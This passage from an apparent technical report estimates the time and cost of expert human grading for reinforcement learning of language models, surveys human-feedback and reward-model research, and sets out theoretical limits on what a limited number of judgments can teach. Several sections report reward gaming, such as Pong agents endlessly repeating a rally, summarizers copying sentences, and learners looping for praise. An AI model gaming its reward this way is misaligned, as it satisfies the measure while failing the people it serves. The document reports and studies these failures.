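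The delay in any one grade is therefore manageable, but keeping pace with the whole run would take far more experts. INTELLECT-3 used 4,096 outputs every 25 minutes, or about 9,800 an hour. If each output took an hour to grade, 9,800 experts would have to be reading at any given moment. Since a person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, grading day and night would take about 41,000 people. R1-Zero produced outputs nearly three times as fast and would need about 113,000. A laboratory that cannot hire on this scale has to slow the run down and either pay for idle hardware or rent it for short periods between rounds.

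### Quicker judgments

All of these estimates scale with the time per output. The table below keeps the run at 1,024,000 outputs and the price at $100 an hour. The last column assumes 512 experts who grade one step at a time.

| Time per output | Example of such a judgment | Expert time | Cost | Duration with 512 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 minutes | a first GDPval comparison | 930 person-years | $186 million | 1.8 working years |
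| 1 hour | the worked example | 512 person-years | $102 million | 1 working year |
| 10 minutes | a short memo | 85 person-years | $17 million | 8 weeks |
| 3 minutes | a student's reading of a proof | 26 person-years | $5.1 million | 2.5 weeks |
| 1 minute | a brief chat reply | 8.5 person-years | $1.7 million | 4 days |
| 5 seconds | a glance at a picture or a sentence | 0.7 person-years | $140,000 | 3 hours |

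At a minute per output, grading the run takes 8.5 person-years, which a well-funded company could easily buy, so "cannot" is too strong. A developer may still choose a cheaper grader for better value, since $1.7 million is more than forty times the cost of the computing. At five seconds per output, the grading costs less than DeepSeek spent on computing for R1-Zero. "Cannot" is closest to true in the top two rows, but even there the obstacles are the price, the number of qualified people and the need to pay again for every run.

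These figures could be higher or lower under different assumptions. Taking a majority vote of three experts would triple the figures in every row. Reading time may also grow during the run. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the median output grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens as the model learned to reason at greater length. The longer output is roughly 3,000 words, which would take more than ten minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A grader with one minute could read only the final answer, not the working.

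But not every output in a run needs an expert. In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used reward models only during the final 400 of 1,700 steps. If those steps also had 512 outputs each, at most 204,800 outputs needed a judgment that no program could make, and fewer in practice, because the stage mixed open-ended requests with maths and code. Grading them at an hour each would still take about 100 person-years and cost about $20 million. At ten minutes each, it would take 17 person-years and cost $3.4 million. A run can also be much shorter. Most of the improvement in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* happened in the first 50 steps of training, which would cost about $5 million to grade at an hour per output and $85,000 at a minute. However, such a short run on a 4-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to what a large model needs.

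The price per hour matters less than the time spent on each grade. Hiring less experienced people at half the price would halve the cost of grading a run, while cutting the reading from an hour to fifteen minutes would reduce it to a quarter. But a shorter reading changes what the expert is judging, since a grader with only a minute could not read the reference files that come with most GDPval tasks.

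### Scores or comparisons

Fully ranking 16 outputs by comparing them in pairs takes more judgments than scoring each one, although people find comparing easier than scoring. Sixteen outputs can be ordered in 16! ways, about 20.9 trillion. Each comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Since 2^44 is about 17.6 trillion and 2^45 is about 35.2 trillion, a full ranking takes at least 45 comparisons, against 16 scores. Comparing every possible pair takes 120.

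Ranking the outputs within each of the example run's 64,000 groups of 16 would take at least 2.9 million comparisons, or 1,440 person-years at an hour each. This overstates the work that ranking adds to reading, because an expert who has already read all 16 outputs can compare two of them much faster than one who sees them for the first time. Ranking still takes at least as long as reading all the outputs.

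GRPO does not need a full ranking. The expert could compare each output with one fixed reference answer and give 1 to those that beat it and 0 to the rest. That takes 16 comparisons per group, the same as the number of scores, and the rewards carry less information. Groups of two would need the fewest comparisons, 512,000 for the run, because one comparison rewards two outputs, but the experts would still read all 1,024,000 outputs. Training a grader on comparisons saves labour because each judgment is reused many times, which direct expert reward does not allow.

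### When a model does the grading

A language model reads far faster than a person, but grading with one can still slow a training run. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Each step used 32 conversations with four outputs each, so ten passes through the data took 1,250 steps and produced 160,000 outputs.

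A second copy of Qwen3-32B graded each criterion in a separate call and reasoned before each verdict. The rubrics averaged 11 criteria, so a step needed about 1,400 verdicts and the run about 1.8 million. Ye and colleagues gave the judge as many GPUs as the training itself, and the trainer had to wait until the judge had scored every output. Reward calculation still took about 70–80% of the time for each step. With instant grading, the steps would have been three to five times as fast.

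Writing the outputs is normally the slowest part of a training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which it took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the step's time, the last for tasks with long outputs. In their own tests it took 49% with ordinary outputs and 58% with long ones. They also report that calls to a judge model and programs that run tests can delay a whole step. The judge in the rubric run could cause such a delay because it also wrote text, 11 times per output.

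Ye and colleagues removed most of the waiting by having the policy grade its own outputs with the same rubrics. This shortened the step by up to 30% on the same number of GPUs and removed the need for separate grading machines. A smaller judge would also save time, but they found that weaker judges gave higher marks. On the hardest part of HealthBench, GPT-4.1 gave the untrained Qwen3-32B an average of 0.147, while Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 0.288.

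Model grading also costs a noticeable amount. At GPT-5's price of about 40 cents per competition proof, grading a million outputs would cost about $410,000, more than DeepSeek's computing bill for R1. Ye and colleagues used open models for most of their grading partly to avoid such fees. Even so, a model judge is about 250 times cheaper than an expert who takes an hour, and a laboratory can grade more outputs by adding machines. Physicians grading the 160,000 medical answers at five minutes each would have needed 6.7 person-years.

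Verifiers can also be slow. DeepSeek wrote that the time needed to evaluate software engineering tasks had kept it from using reinforcement learning on them at large scale, and that R1 improved little on them as a result. For shorter checks, it ran the verifiers while the policy was still writing, which hid the delay. Prime Intellect ran more than 4,000 isolated test environments at once to score the code in its run. If minutes of automated testing can keep a developer from training on a category of tasks at large scale, an hour of human reading is a much greater obstacle. DeepSeek also left out mathematical proofs because it found their correctness hard to determine.

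### Long agent tasks

Some of the newest training involves tasks that take the policy many steps, such as searching the web and writing a research report. These runs use far fewer outputs, so the calculation is different.

*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) is a system that drafts and revises long reports. The last stage of its training optimized the whole process on 500 user queries, using 50 steps, a batch size of eight and four outputs per query. That makes 1,600 reports if the batch size refers to queries. The stage took about four days on eight GPUs. *QUEST* (2026), a deep research agent, trained for 80 steps with a batch size of 64 and eight outputs per prompt, and could call tools up to 100 times per attempt. It produced 5,120 outputs in total if the batch size refers to outputs, or 40,960 if it refers to prompts.

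The outputs are longer and take longer to grade. The table shows expert time and cost at $100 an hour, assuming each output takes either 109 minutes to grade, as in GDPval, or a full eight-hour day.

| Run | Outputs | 109 minutes each | Eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentCPM-Report* | 1,600 | 1.5 person-years, $290,000 | 6.4 person-years, $1.3 million |
| *QUEST*, lower count | 5,120 | 4.7 person-years, $930,000 | 20 person-years, $4.1 million |
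| *QUEST*, higher count | 40,960 | 37 person-years, $7.4 million | 164 person-years, $33 million |

Experts could grade the smallest of these runs with a tolerable delay. A step of the report-writing run took almost two hours and produced 32 reports, so 32 experts could read one each in about the time the GPUs needed to write them. All the grading would take roughly 11 working days.

This may not hold for other runs. Both runs started from a model that had already had supervised training on similar tasks, and *AgentCPM-Report* had also gone through 200 steps of reinforcement learning on single actions, which needed about 12,800 additional rewards. Both runs were small by the standards of a large laboratory. Prime Intellect's scores were still rising when it stopped training, and it expected substantial further gains from more training on agent tasks. A developer who continued training would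 soon need grades for tens or hundreds of thousands of outputs again.

Grading an agent properly may also take longer than reading its report. An expert has to open the sources to check whether they support a claim, and read a log of up to 100 tool calls to check whether the agent behaved well. In Prime Intellect's software engineering tasks, the limit was 200 turns. An expert who spent eight hours on a report would probably be doing much of the research again.

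Expert grading becomes less expensive relative to computing as tasks get longer. At $2 per GPU-hour, the report-writing stage cost about $1,500, or roughly a dollar per report, 25 times the computing cost of each R1-Zero output. An hour of grading therefore costs about 100 times as much as the computing for a report, compared with 2,600 times for an R1-Zero output. If an agent used $100 of computing on a single attempt, an hour of expert time would only double the cost of the run. The limit would then be the number of qualified people, since a laboratory that could afford 100,000 such attempts would still need 50 person-years to read them.

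## Experiments with people giving the reward, and with a model learned from them

People rewarded learning machines directly for years before anyone trained a language model on human judgments. This worked because the tasks were small. Larger tasks took many more hours of human attention, much as in the calculations for R1-Zero. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind got around this by collecting a few thousand human judgments and training a model to predict the rest. Reward models for language developed from that work.

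### People as the source of reward

In the early systems, a person watched the learner act and sent a signal of approval or disapproval, which the learner treated as an ordinary reward to maximize. Isbell and colleagues used this approach in 2001 with Cobot, a software agent in an online chat room that learned from its users' feedback, and Pilarski and colleagues used it in 2011 with the controller of a prosthetic arm. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) count both among the approach's successes but note that it often failed because a learner could find a loop of behaviour that kept earning praise without making progress.

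*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system that trains a model to predict how much a person would approve of each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction. This is an early case of learning a person's reward instead of using it directly. The agent doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had considered an action's long-term effects before approving of it. Since the agent chooses actions using the model, it can continue after the trainer has left.

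Nine people trained TAMER agents to play the puzzle game Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the fastest comparable program without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The best programs without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

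MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that people don't reward an action on its merits alone. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, and in the last round every trainer saw the same mediocre first step. On a scale from −50 to +50, trainers whose dog had behaved badly until then gave that step +9.8 on average. The average was −18.3 among trainers whose dog had already been walking the mediocre route, and −10.8 among those whose dog had been walking the best route. The trainers were rewarding improvement over what they had come to expect.

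This is close to the definition of an advantage, and MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH, on the resemblance. After each action *a* in a situation *s*, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction that makes the action more probable, α is a step size and *f* is the person's feedback. GRPO uses an update of the same general form, with a calculated advantage where COACH has the human signal. If *f* really equals the advantage, the update reliably climbs to a local optimum. Feedback also dies away as it should: once the policy always takes the good action, that action is no better than the policy's average, its advantage is zero, and the trainer can stop.

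The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of them used a game controller to train it to follow a ball, back away from it, and perform three similar behaviours. Training each behaviour took under two minutes, including the time spent checking that it worked. The robot made about 3,600 decisions in two minutes, far too many to reward one by one, so the algorithm spread each button press over a stretch of recent decisions and shifted it back by 0.2 seconds to allow for the trainer's reaction time. The researchers also built the robot's visual features by hand, so it only had to learn how to respond to two coloured objects.

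Later versions removed the hand-built features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) added a deep neural network to TAMER and trained it to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. After fifteen minutes of feedback, the agent often beat its trainer, in a game where several leading methods scored 35 to 70 out of 270 after days of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) added a deep network to COACH and tested it in the 3D game Minecraft. Direct human reward can therefore train a neural network, provided that the policy needs only minutes of experience. Warnell and colleagues' agent learned from a few thousand steps, and they had first trained the image-processing part of the network on unlabeled frames.

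### The cost of watching everything

Most deep reinforcement learning needs far more experience than this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They wanted to cut feedback by several orders of magnitude. They also pointed out that in COACH the policy learns only while the trainer gives feedback.

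Each of their Atari runs lasted 50 million timesteps, which is about 926 hours of play at the 15 timesteps per second of the clips they showed to people. One person would need 23 working weeks to watch one run of one game in real time. That would cost roughly $6,700 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a run cost about $25.

### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of the play and trained a reward model to score all of it. Their method consists of three processes:

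1. The policy plays, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the policy's play, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

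The three processes run at the same time. The first sends clips to the second, the second sends judgments to the third, and the third sends an updated reward model back to the first. The policy never has to wait for a person, so slow human judgment delays improvements to the reward model but doesn't leave the hardware idle.

The reward model predicts a reward for every timestep, and a clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other. In this way, a single judgment on 25 timesteps yields a predicted reward for each of them. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs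 that the person couldn't compare.

They tried to have people judge the pairs that would improve the reward model most. They trained three reward models on different samples of the data, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. The method was crude, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better. For the simulated robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy and the rest at a falling rate during training, so that the reward model started out usable and kept up as the policy reached new situations.

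### What the labels achieved

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. Each simulated robot task, which involved running, swimming or balancing, needed 700 queries, and each Atari game needed 5,500. This took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. Each query compared two clips of 25 timesteps, so 5,500 queries covered 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of a 50-million-step run. This is consistent with the paper's statement that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the interactions. At minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit, because non-expert labour and computing now cost about the same.

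With 700 labels, the robots came close to what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward on all eight tasks. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient as labels from a simulated judge who always picked the clip with the higher true reward, except on one task, where they were better. The contractors had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which was a more useful hint than the programmed bonus for the same thing.

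The Atari games were harder. Even with simulated labels, agents improved a good deal on Space Invaders and Breakout but never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels usually did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as a simulated set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because contractors made errors, disagreed with one another on the same run, and worked at uneven hours, which bunched the labels around narrow stretches of play. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because the clips, each under two seconds long, were too confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true reward with a similar algorithm. Random exploration rarely gets the agent past another car, so the true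 reward seldom arrives, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one.

In these comparisons, each task had a single run with human labels, while the results for the other conditions are averages of three or five runs. Luck could therefore have made the human results somewhat better or worse.

The method also taught behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 queries and less than an hour of feedback. In these cases the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

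### Labels collected too early

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. When they collected all the labels at the beginning of training instead of throughout it, the results were poor. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part in strange ways. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally endlessly.

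A simulated judge supplied the labels in these tests, so human error can't explain the failure. The labels were correct, but in Pong they described only the play of an untrained policy, and the reward model then had to score behaviour unlike anything it had seen. Tian and colleagues studied a different kind of staleness in GRPO, where the outputs were old but a program had scored each one correctly. That staleness reduced accuracy only slightly. A stale reward model is more dangerous because training pushes the policy toward behaviour that the model overrates.

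Christiano and colleagues also tested clips of different lengths. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, and beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which understanding the situation no longer took up most of the time.

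### Ratings of translations

Two 2018 studies of machine translation tried using human ratings directly as rewards. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared this with using rewards from a model learned from the same ratings. University students rated 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks, some on a five-point scale and others by choosing between two translations. The researchers then tried to improve a translation system that had trained on other kinds of text.

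The direct method raised the probability of the rated translations in proportion to their ratings. The learned method trained a reward model on the ratings, then used it to score five new translations that the system sampled for each sentence. The researchers also simulated a perfectly consistent rater by automatically comparing each translation with a human reference. The table gives the results in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

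| Source of the reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (the starting system) | 27.0 |
| 800 human-rated translations, used directly | 27.5 |
| The same 800 with simulated ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on the human ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on the simulated ratings | 28.2 |
| Simulated rating for every new translation | 32.5 |

Replacing the students with a consistent rater made almost no difference, which suggests that the small number of ratings limited the system more than their noise did. The reward model doubled the gain from the same 800 translations but still reached only a fifth of the gain that rating every output would have achieved. Part of its gain may not come from the students' ratings, because Kreutzer and colleagues also trained it on 90,000 automatically scored translations from other subject areas to keep it from memorizing so few ratings.

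Agreement among the students was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for the five-point scale and 0.24 for comparisons, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting for each rater's habit of using the high or low end of the five-point scale raised its alpha to 0.28, and keeping only the eight raters who were most consistent with themselves raised it to 0.51. A reward model trained on the scores was better than one trained on the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had found comparisons easier for people to give consistently, so whether comparing works better than scoring seems to depend on the task.

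*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used far more ratings, of much lower quality. Shoppers on eBay gave 148,000 star ratings to about 69,000 product titles translated from English into Spanish. Training with the stars as rewards changed the BLEU score from 28.4 to 28.2, and shuffling the stars among the titles gave the same result. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers may have been rating the product, the picture or the purchase rather than the translation. The annotators hardly agreed with one another either, so star ratings of product titles may be unreliable whoever gives them.

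The shoppers' searches were more useful. The researchers took titles that people had clicked after a search and rewarded translations for containing the words of the search. The resulting translations matched shoppers' search words better than those of a system that only imitated the logged translations (68% against 63%), although BLEU hardly differed (34.5 against 34.4). Most of the gain in BLEU over the starting system came simply from training on translated product titles.

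### Summaries and instructions

OpenAI brought the 2017 method to large language models. In an early attempt, the researchers collected labels continuously while the policy trained, and the model learned mostly to copy sentences from the source text. The labellers liked copied sentences, but the researchers thought the summaries were poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers instead sent comparisons to the labellers in large batches, and after each batch they retrained the models on all the data collected so far. They also trained the labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept measuring how often the labellers agreed with them.

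The task was to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers, who had written the task, agreed with one another 73% of the time. The reward model therefore learned from uncertain judgements, as would a model trained on the judgements of GDPval's experts, who agreed 71% of the time.

The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained against a reward model fitted to such comparisons, to the original poster's own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The trained policies had learned to write longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy to the originals about 65% of the time.

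Stiennon and colleagues guarded against the failure seen in Pong by changing the reward itself. For a post *x* and a summary *y*, the policy received

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the current policy, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that has become much more probable than it was at the start loses some of its reward. Averaged over the policy's summaries, the penalty is β times the KL divergence. It keeps the policy near the kind of text that the labellers had judged. This lets a developer collect labels in a few batches, but the policy can then improve only so far before it needs new ones.

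The labels saved less human work here than in Atari. The 64,832 comparisons cover up to 130,000 summaries, and the researchers had about 117,000 posts to train on, so if the policy had summarized each post once, people would have judged roughly as many summaries as it wrote. The savings come from reusing the comparisons for both sizes of model, and from the reward model's ability to score any number of further summaries with almost no extra work.

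In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general instructions, in work that led to ChatGPT. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) limit *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to methods in which the learner doesn't have to wait for a person, which they consider essential for practical use. Direct reward in the style of COACH doesn't meet this condition.

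### Why seconds were enough

Learning a reward model reduces the number of judgments but not the time each one takes. The Atari experiments needed only 5,500 comparisons, at about four seconds each. At GDPval's 109 minutes each, the same number would take about 10,000 hours, or five person-years, and cost $1.1 million at Mercor's average rate. The 64,832 comparisons of summaries would take 59 person-years and cost $13 million.

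This is still far less than the 2,660 person-years that direct expert reward would have required for R1-Zero. A large laboratory could therefore afford a reward model trained by experts, though it would cost far more than in 2017. The estimate also assumes that a model needs about as many comparisons to learn what makes a good legal memo as it does for a good summary. It could need more, because the quality of a memo depends on more things. It could also need fewer, because today's language models start with much more knowledge of law than the 2020 models had of any subject.

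The judgments could be short because the tasks were easy to understand. Christiano and colleagues described each task to their contractors in a sentence or two, and for Atari had them play the game for five minutes first. Stiennon and colleagues likewise used only Reddit forums that the general public could understand. Christiano and colleagues also told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. Judging a clip on its own works when the quality of the whole is roughly the sum of the quality of its parts, as it is for a robot that should keep moving to the right.

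Expert work seldom divides in this way. A paragraph of a legal memo can read well and still rest on a case that a later court overruled, and a spreadsheet cell can be wrong only because of a figure in another file. An expert shown excerpts that take two seconds to read would mostly judge their style, and the reward model would learn to reward style. The expert could judge whole documents instead, but would then need the preparation that helps make a GDPval comparison so slow.

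## Theory: what a limited number of judgments can teach

If each judgment takes an expert an hour, a developer can collect thousands of judgments, perhaps tens of thousands, but not the millions that a large run uses. Having only a few thousand judgments limits how much a policy can learn, and how much it learns within that limit depends partly on how the developer uses them.

### Why a label on one output is used up

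R1-Zero needed 512 rewards per step for 10,400 steps. If a developer with 10,000 expert scores used each one to reward a single output directly, the scores would last 10,000 / 512 = 19.5 steps of such a run, about 0.2% of the total.

Each score changes the policy by making one output slightly more or less probable. Some of this effect carries over to similar outputs, so favouring one well-argued memo also favours others like it. But at step 20 the policy writes 512 new outputs, which the old scores do not rank. Repeated updates on the same outputs let the policy learn more from each score, though the gain is limited with standard GRPO.

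A reward model trained on the same 10,000 labels can score an unlimited number of new outputs, whether at step 20, at step 10,400 or in the next run. Its scores are less accurate than the experts' labels, and its errors recur wherever similar outputs turn up.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind to compare updating the policy directly from labels with using the labels to train a reward model. In place of human judges, a much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, picked between pairs of responses. Updating the policy directly from those choices worked somewhat better than the usual offline procedure, in which a developer collects every label on outputs of the starting model, fits a reward model and only then trains the policy. It was not competitive with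 an online method that updated a reward model and the policy together after every 64 choices. These results may not hold for other versions of direct updating, and the researchers don't describe the versions they tried in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

The online method trains on many more pairs of responses than it collects choices. For every 64 choices, the policy generates 2,048 responses, and the reward model supplies the training signal for 512 ordered pairs of them. Half of those pairs come from a second set of prompts, for which the step collects no choices.

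### Asking only about unfamiliar outputs

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, describe a layer between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a human judge. The layer keeps a list of all the reward functions (rules that give every output a score) that fit the judge's answers so far. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward for an output, three things happen:

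1. The layer calculates how much better the output is than a fixed reference output, according to each reward function still on the list.
2. If they all give nearly the same figure, the layer returns it, and nobody has to judge anything.
3. If they disagree, the judge compares the output with the reference many times. The layer converts the share of wins into a reward gap, by running a formula such as Bradley-Terry backwards, and removes the reward functions that don't fit.

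Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons this takes is at most

d² / (α² × g²)

where d measures how complex the candidate reward functions are, α is the smallest slope of the curve that links a reward gap to the probability of a preference, and g is the error in rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The number of rollouts doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer run needs no more judgments once the reward function is known well enough. Wang and colleagues contrast this with labelling every rollout, where the judge's workload grows in proportion to the run.

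The bound can still be very large. In the simplest example, a small world with a finite number of situations and actions, the worst-case number of comparisons is SA / (α²H) times the worst-case number of rollouts, where SA is the number of situation–action pairs and H is the length of a rollout. Under the Bradley-Terry model α is at most 1/4, so with 1,000 pairs and 10 actions per rollout the factor is at least 1,600. The method also relies on averaging many independent answers to the same comparison. A developer could get those from a crowd, but would struggle to get them from one expert who remembers the first answer.

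Comparisons show which output is better but not always by how much, however many are collected. Suppose a judge always picks the better of two outputs and ranks A above B and B above C. One policy always produces B, and another produces A or C with equal probability. If the true scores are 9, 6 and 4, the second policy is better on average (6.5 against 6). If they are 7, 6 and 1, the first is better (6 against 4). The judge gives the same answers in both cases. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify from such a judge. A judge who wavers between close outputs is more informative, because the frequency of wavering shows the size of the gap. But the developer then has to know the curve that relates frequency to gap, and without it the problem can be unsolvable even with only two candidates. Some people also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set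 of scores can reproduce. For such judges, Wang and colleagues aim instead for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other.

### Asking in batches

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call feedback at every round impractical, so their algorithm asks for it in batches. It collects pairs of rollouts until comparing them would add a set amount of information about the reward function, then sends out the whole batch, which several people can judge in parallel. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. If the reward depends on ten features, suitably scaled, and the algorithm sends a batch whenever the measure of information doubles, 10,000 pairs need at most about 100 batches.

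Before sending a batch, the algorithm also picks pairs that differ in the features it has the least information about, stopping when the selection is as informative as one question about every pair. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a program replacing the human judge. The version that selected its questions reached the highest reward with far fewer comparisons than the others. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result, because an earlier theorem shows that in the worst case the number of comparisons must still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Batches reliably shorten the wait, but whether they also save judgments depends on the task.

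Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving in judgments from choosing which questions to ask, and their result is for language models. They attached 100 small extra networks to the reward model, each trained on the same choices from a different random start. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt and, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, the judge sees the pair on which the networks disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this matched offline training on 200,000. The offline baseline is easy to beat. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a theoretical paper from 2025, also criticizes offline training for using expensive feedback inefficiently, because it cannot explore as it learns. Asghari and colleagues also claim a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they extrapolated this from fitted curves, well beyond their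 data.

### A ceiling on the gain

All these methods try to get more out of each judgment. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much there is to get. Their model strips the problem down:

- There is a large stock of possible responses. Each has a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
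- A prompt makes some of the responses admissible. Each is admissible with probability p, independently of the others. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well judgments on one prompt carry over to another.
- A judge compares M pairs of responses, which the developer chooses without knowing the rewards or the prompt.
- The starting policy picks an admissible response without knowing the rewards, so on average it earns μ. The trained policy sees the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy must average no more than K.

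Under these assumptions, whatever method the developer uses, the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

with natural logarithms. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is the smaller, the policy isn't moving far enough to use what the labels contain. If the logarithm is the smaller, the labels have run out, and moving further can't raise the limit. In practice it can do harm, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in experiments where the gold reward rose with divergence and then fell.

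The table shows the limit for p = 0.001, with K large enough not to matter. The third column converts the divergence into the corresponding N for a common use of a reward model, which is to sample N outputs and keep the one with the highest score. The last column prices each comparison at $202 (109 minutes at Mercor's average rate).

| Comparisons (M) | Ceiling on the gain | K needed to reach it, as a best-of-N choice | Cost with experts |
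|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5σ | best of 7 | $200,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.5σ | best of 56 | $2 million |
| 100,000 | 3.3σ | best of 550 | $20 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9σ | best of 5,400 | $202 million |

Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling from 2.5σ to 3.9σ. In a normal distribution, about one output in 150 is at least 2.5σ above the mean and about one in 20,000 is at least 3.9σ above it, so the extra labels make a real difference. But at expert prices they cost $200 million, and a ceiling of 5σ would take about 134 million comparisons.

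### Why the ceiling holds

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by K and once by M.

For K, it starts from the fact that the starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards. The reward of its choice is therefore an ordinary random draw, which is seldom far above the mean. A general inequality limits how much any average can change between two probability distributions that are K apart. Applied here, it gives

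gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The proof for M starts by counting the responses the judge has seen. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM on average are admissible for a given prompt. Any response outside the comparisons has an expected reward of μ, whatever the labels are, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best admissible response the judge has seen. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Setting n = 2pM + 1, where the 1 accounts for the option of gaining nothing, gives the other half of the formula.

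The ceiling in this argument depends only on how many responses the judge labels, so it would be the same even if the judge gave each one its exact gold reward. More careful judging can bring a policy closer to the ceiling, but only labelling more responses can raise it. For a laboratory with a fixed number of expert hours, this favours quick judgments on many outputs, as long as the judgments still reflect the expert's standard.

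Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come reasonably close to the ceiling. The developer takes √(2M) responses, which is 141 for 10,000 comparisons, and has the judge compare every pair to rank them completely. The policy then samples a few admissible ones and picks the highest ranked. For very large M and K, the gain is at least σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). The square root inside the logarithm halves the logarithm, so the guarantee and the ceiling differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. The same holds if the judge errs as the Bradley-Terry model describes, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

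The result gives much less assurance at smaller scales. It requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which at p = 0.001 means at least 8 million comparisons, so it covers no row of the table. Even where it applies, the guaranteed gain for a finite M includes a constant factor below 0.1. A real developer might therefore fall far short of the ceilings in the table.

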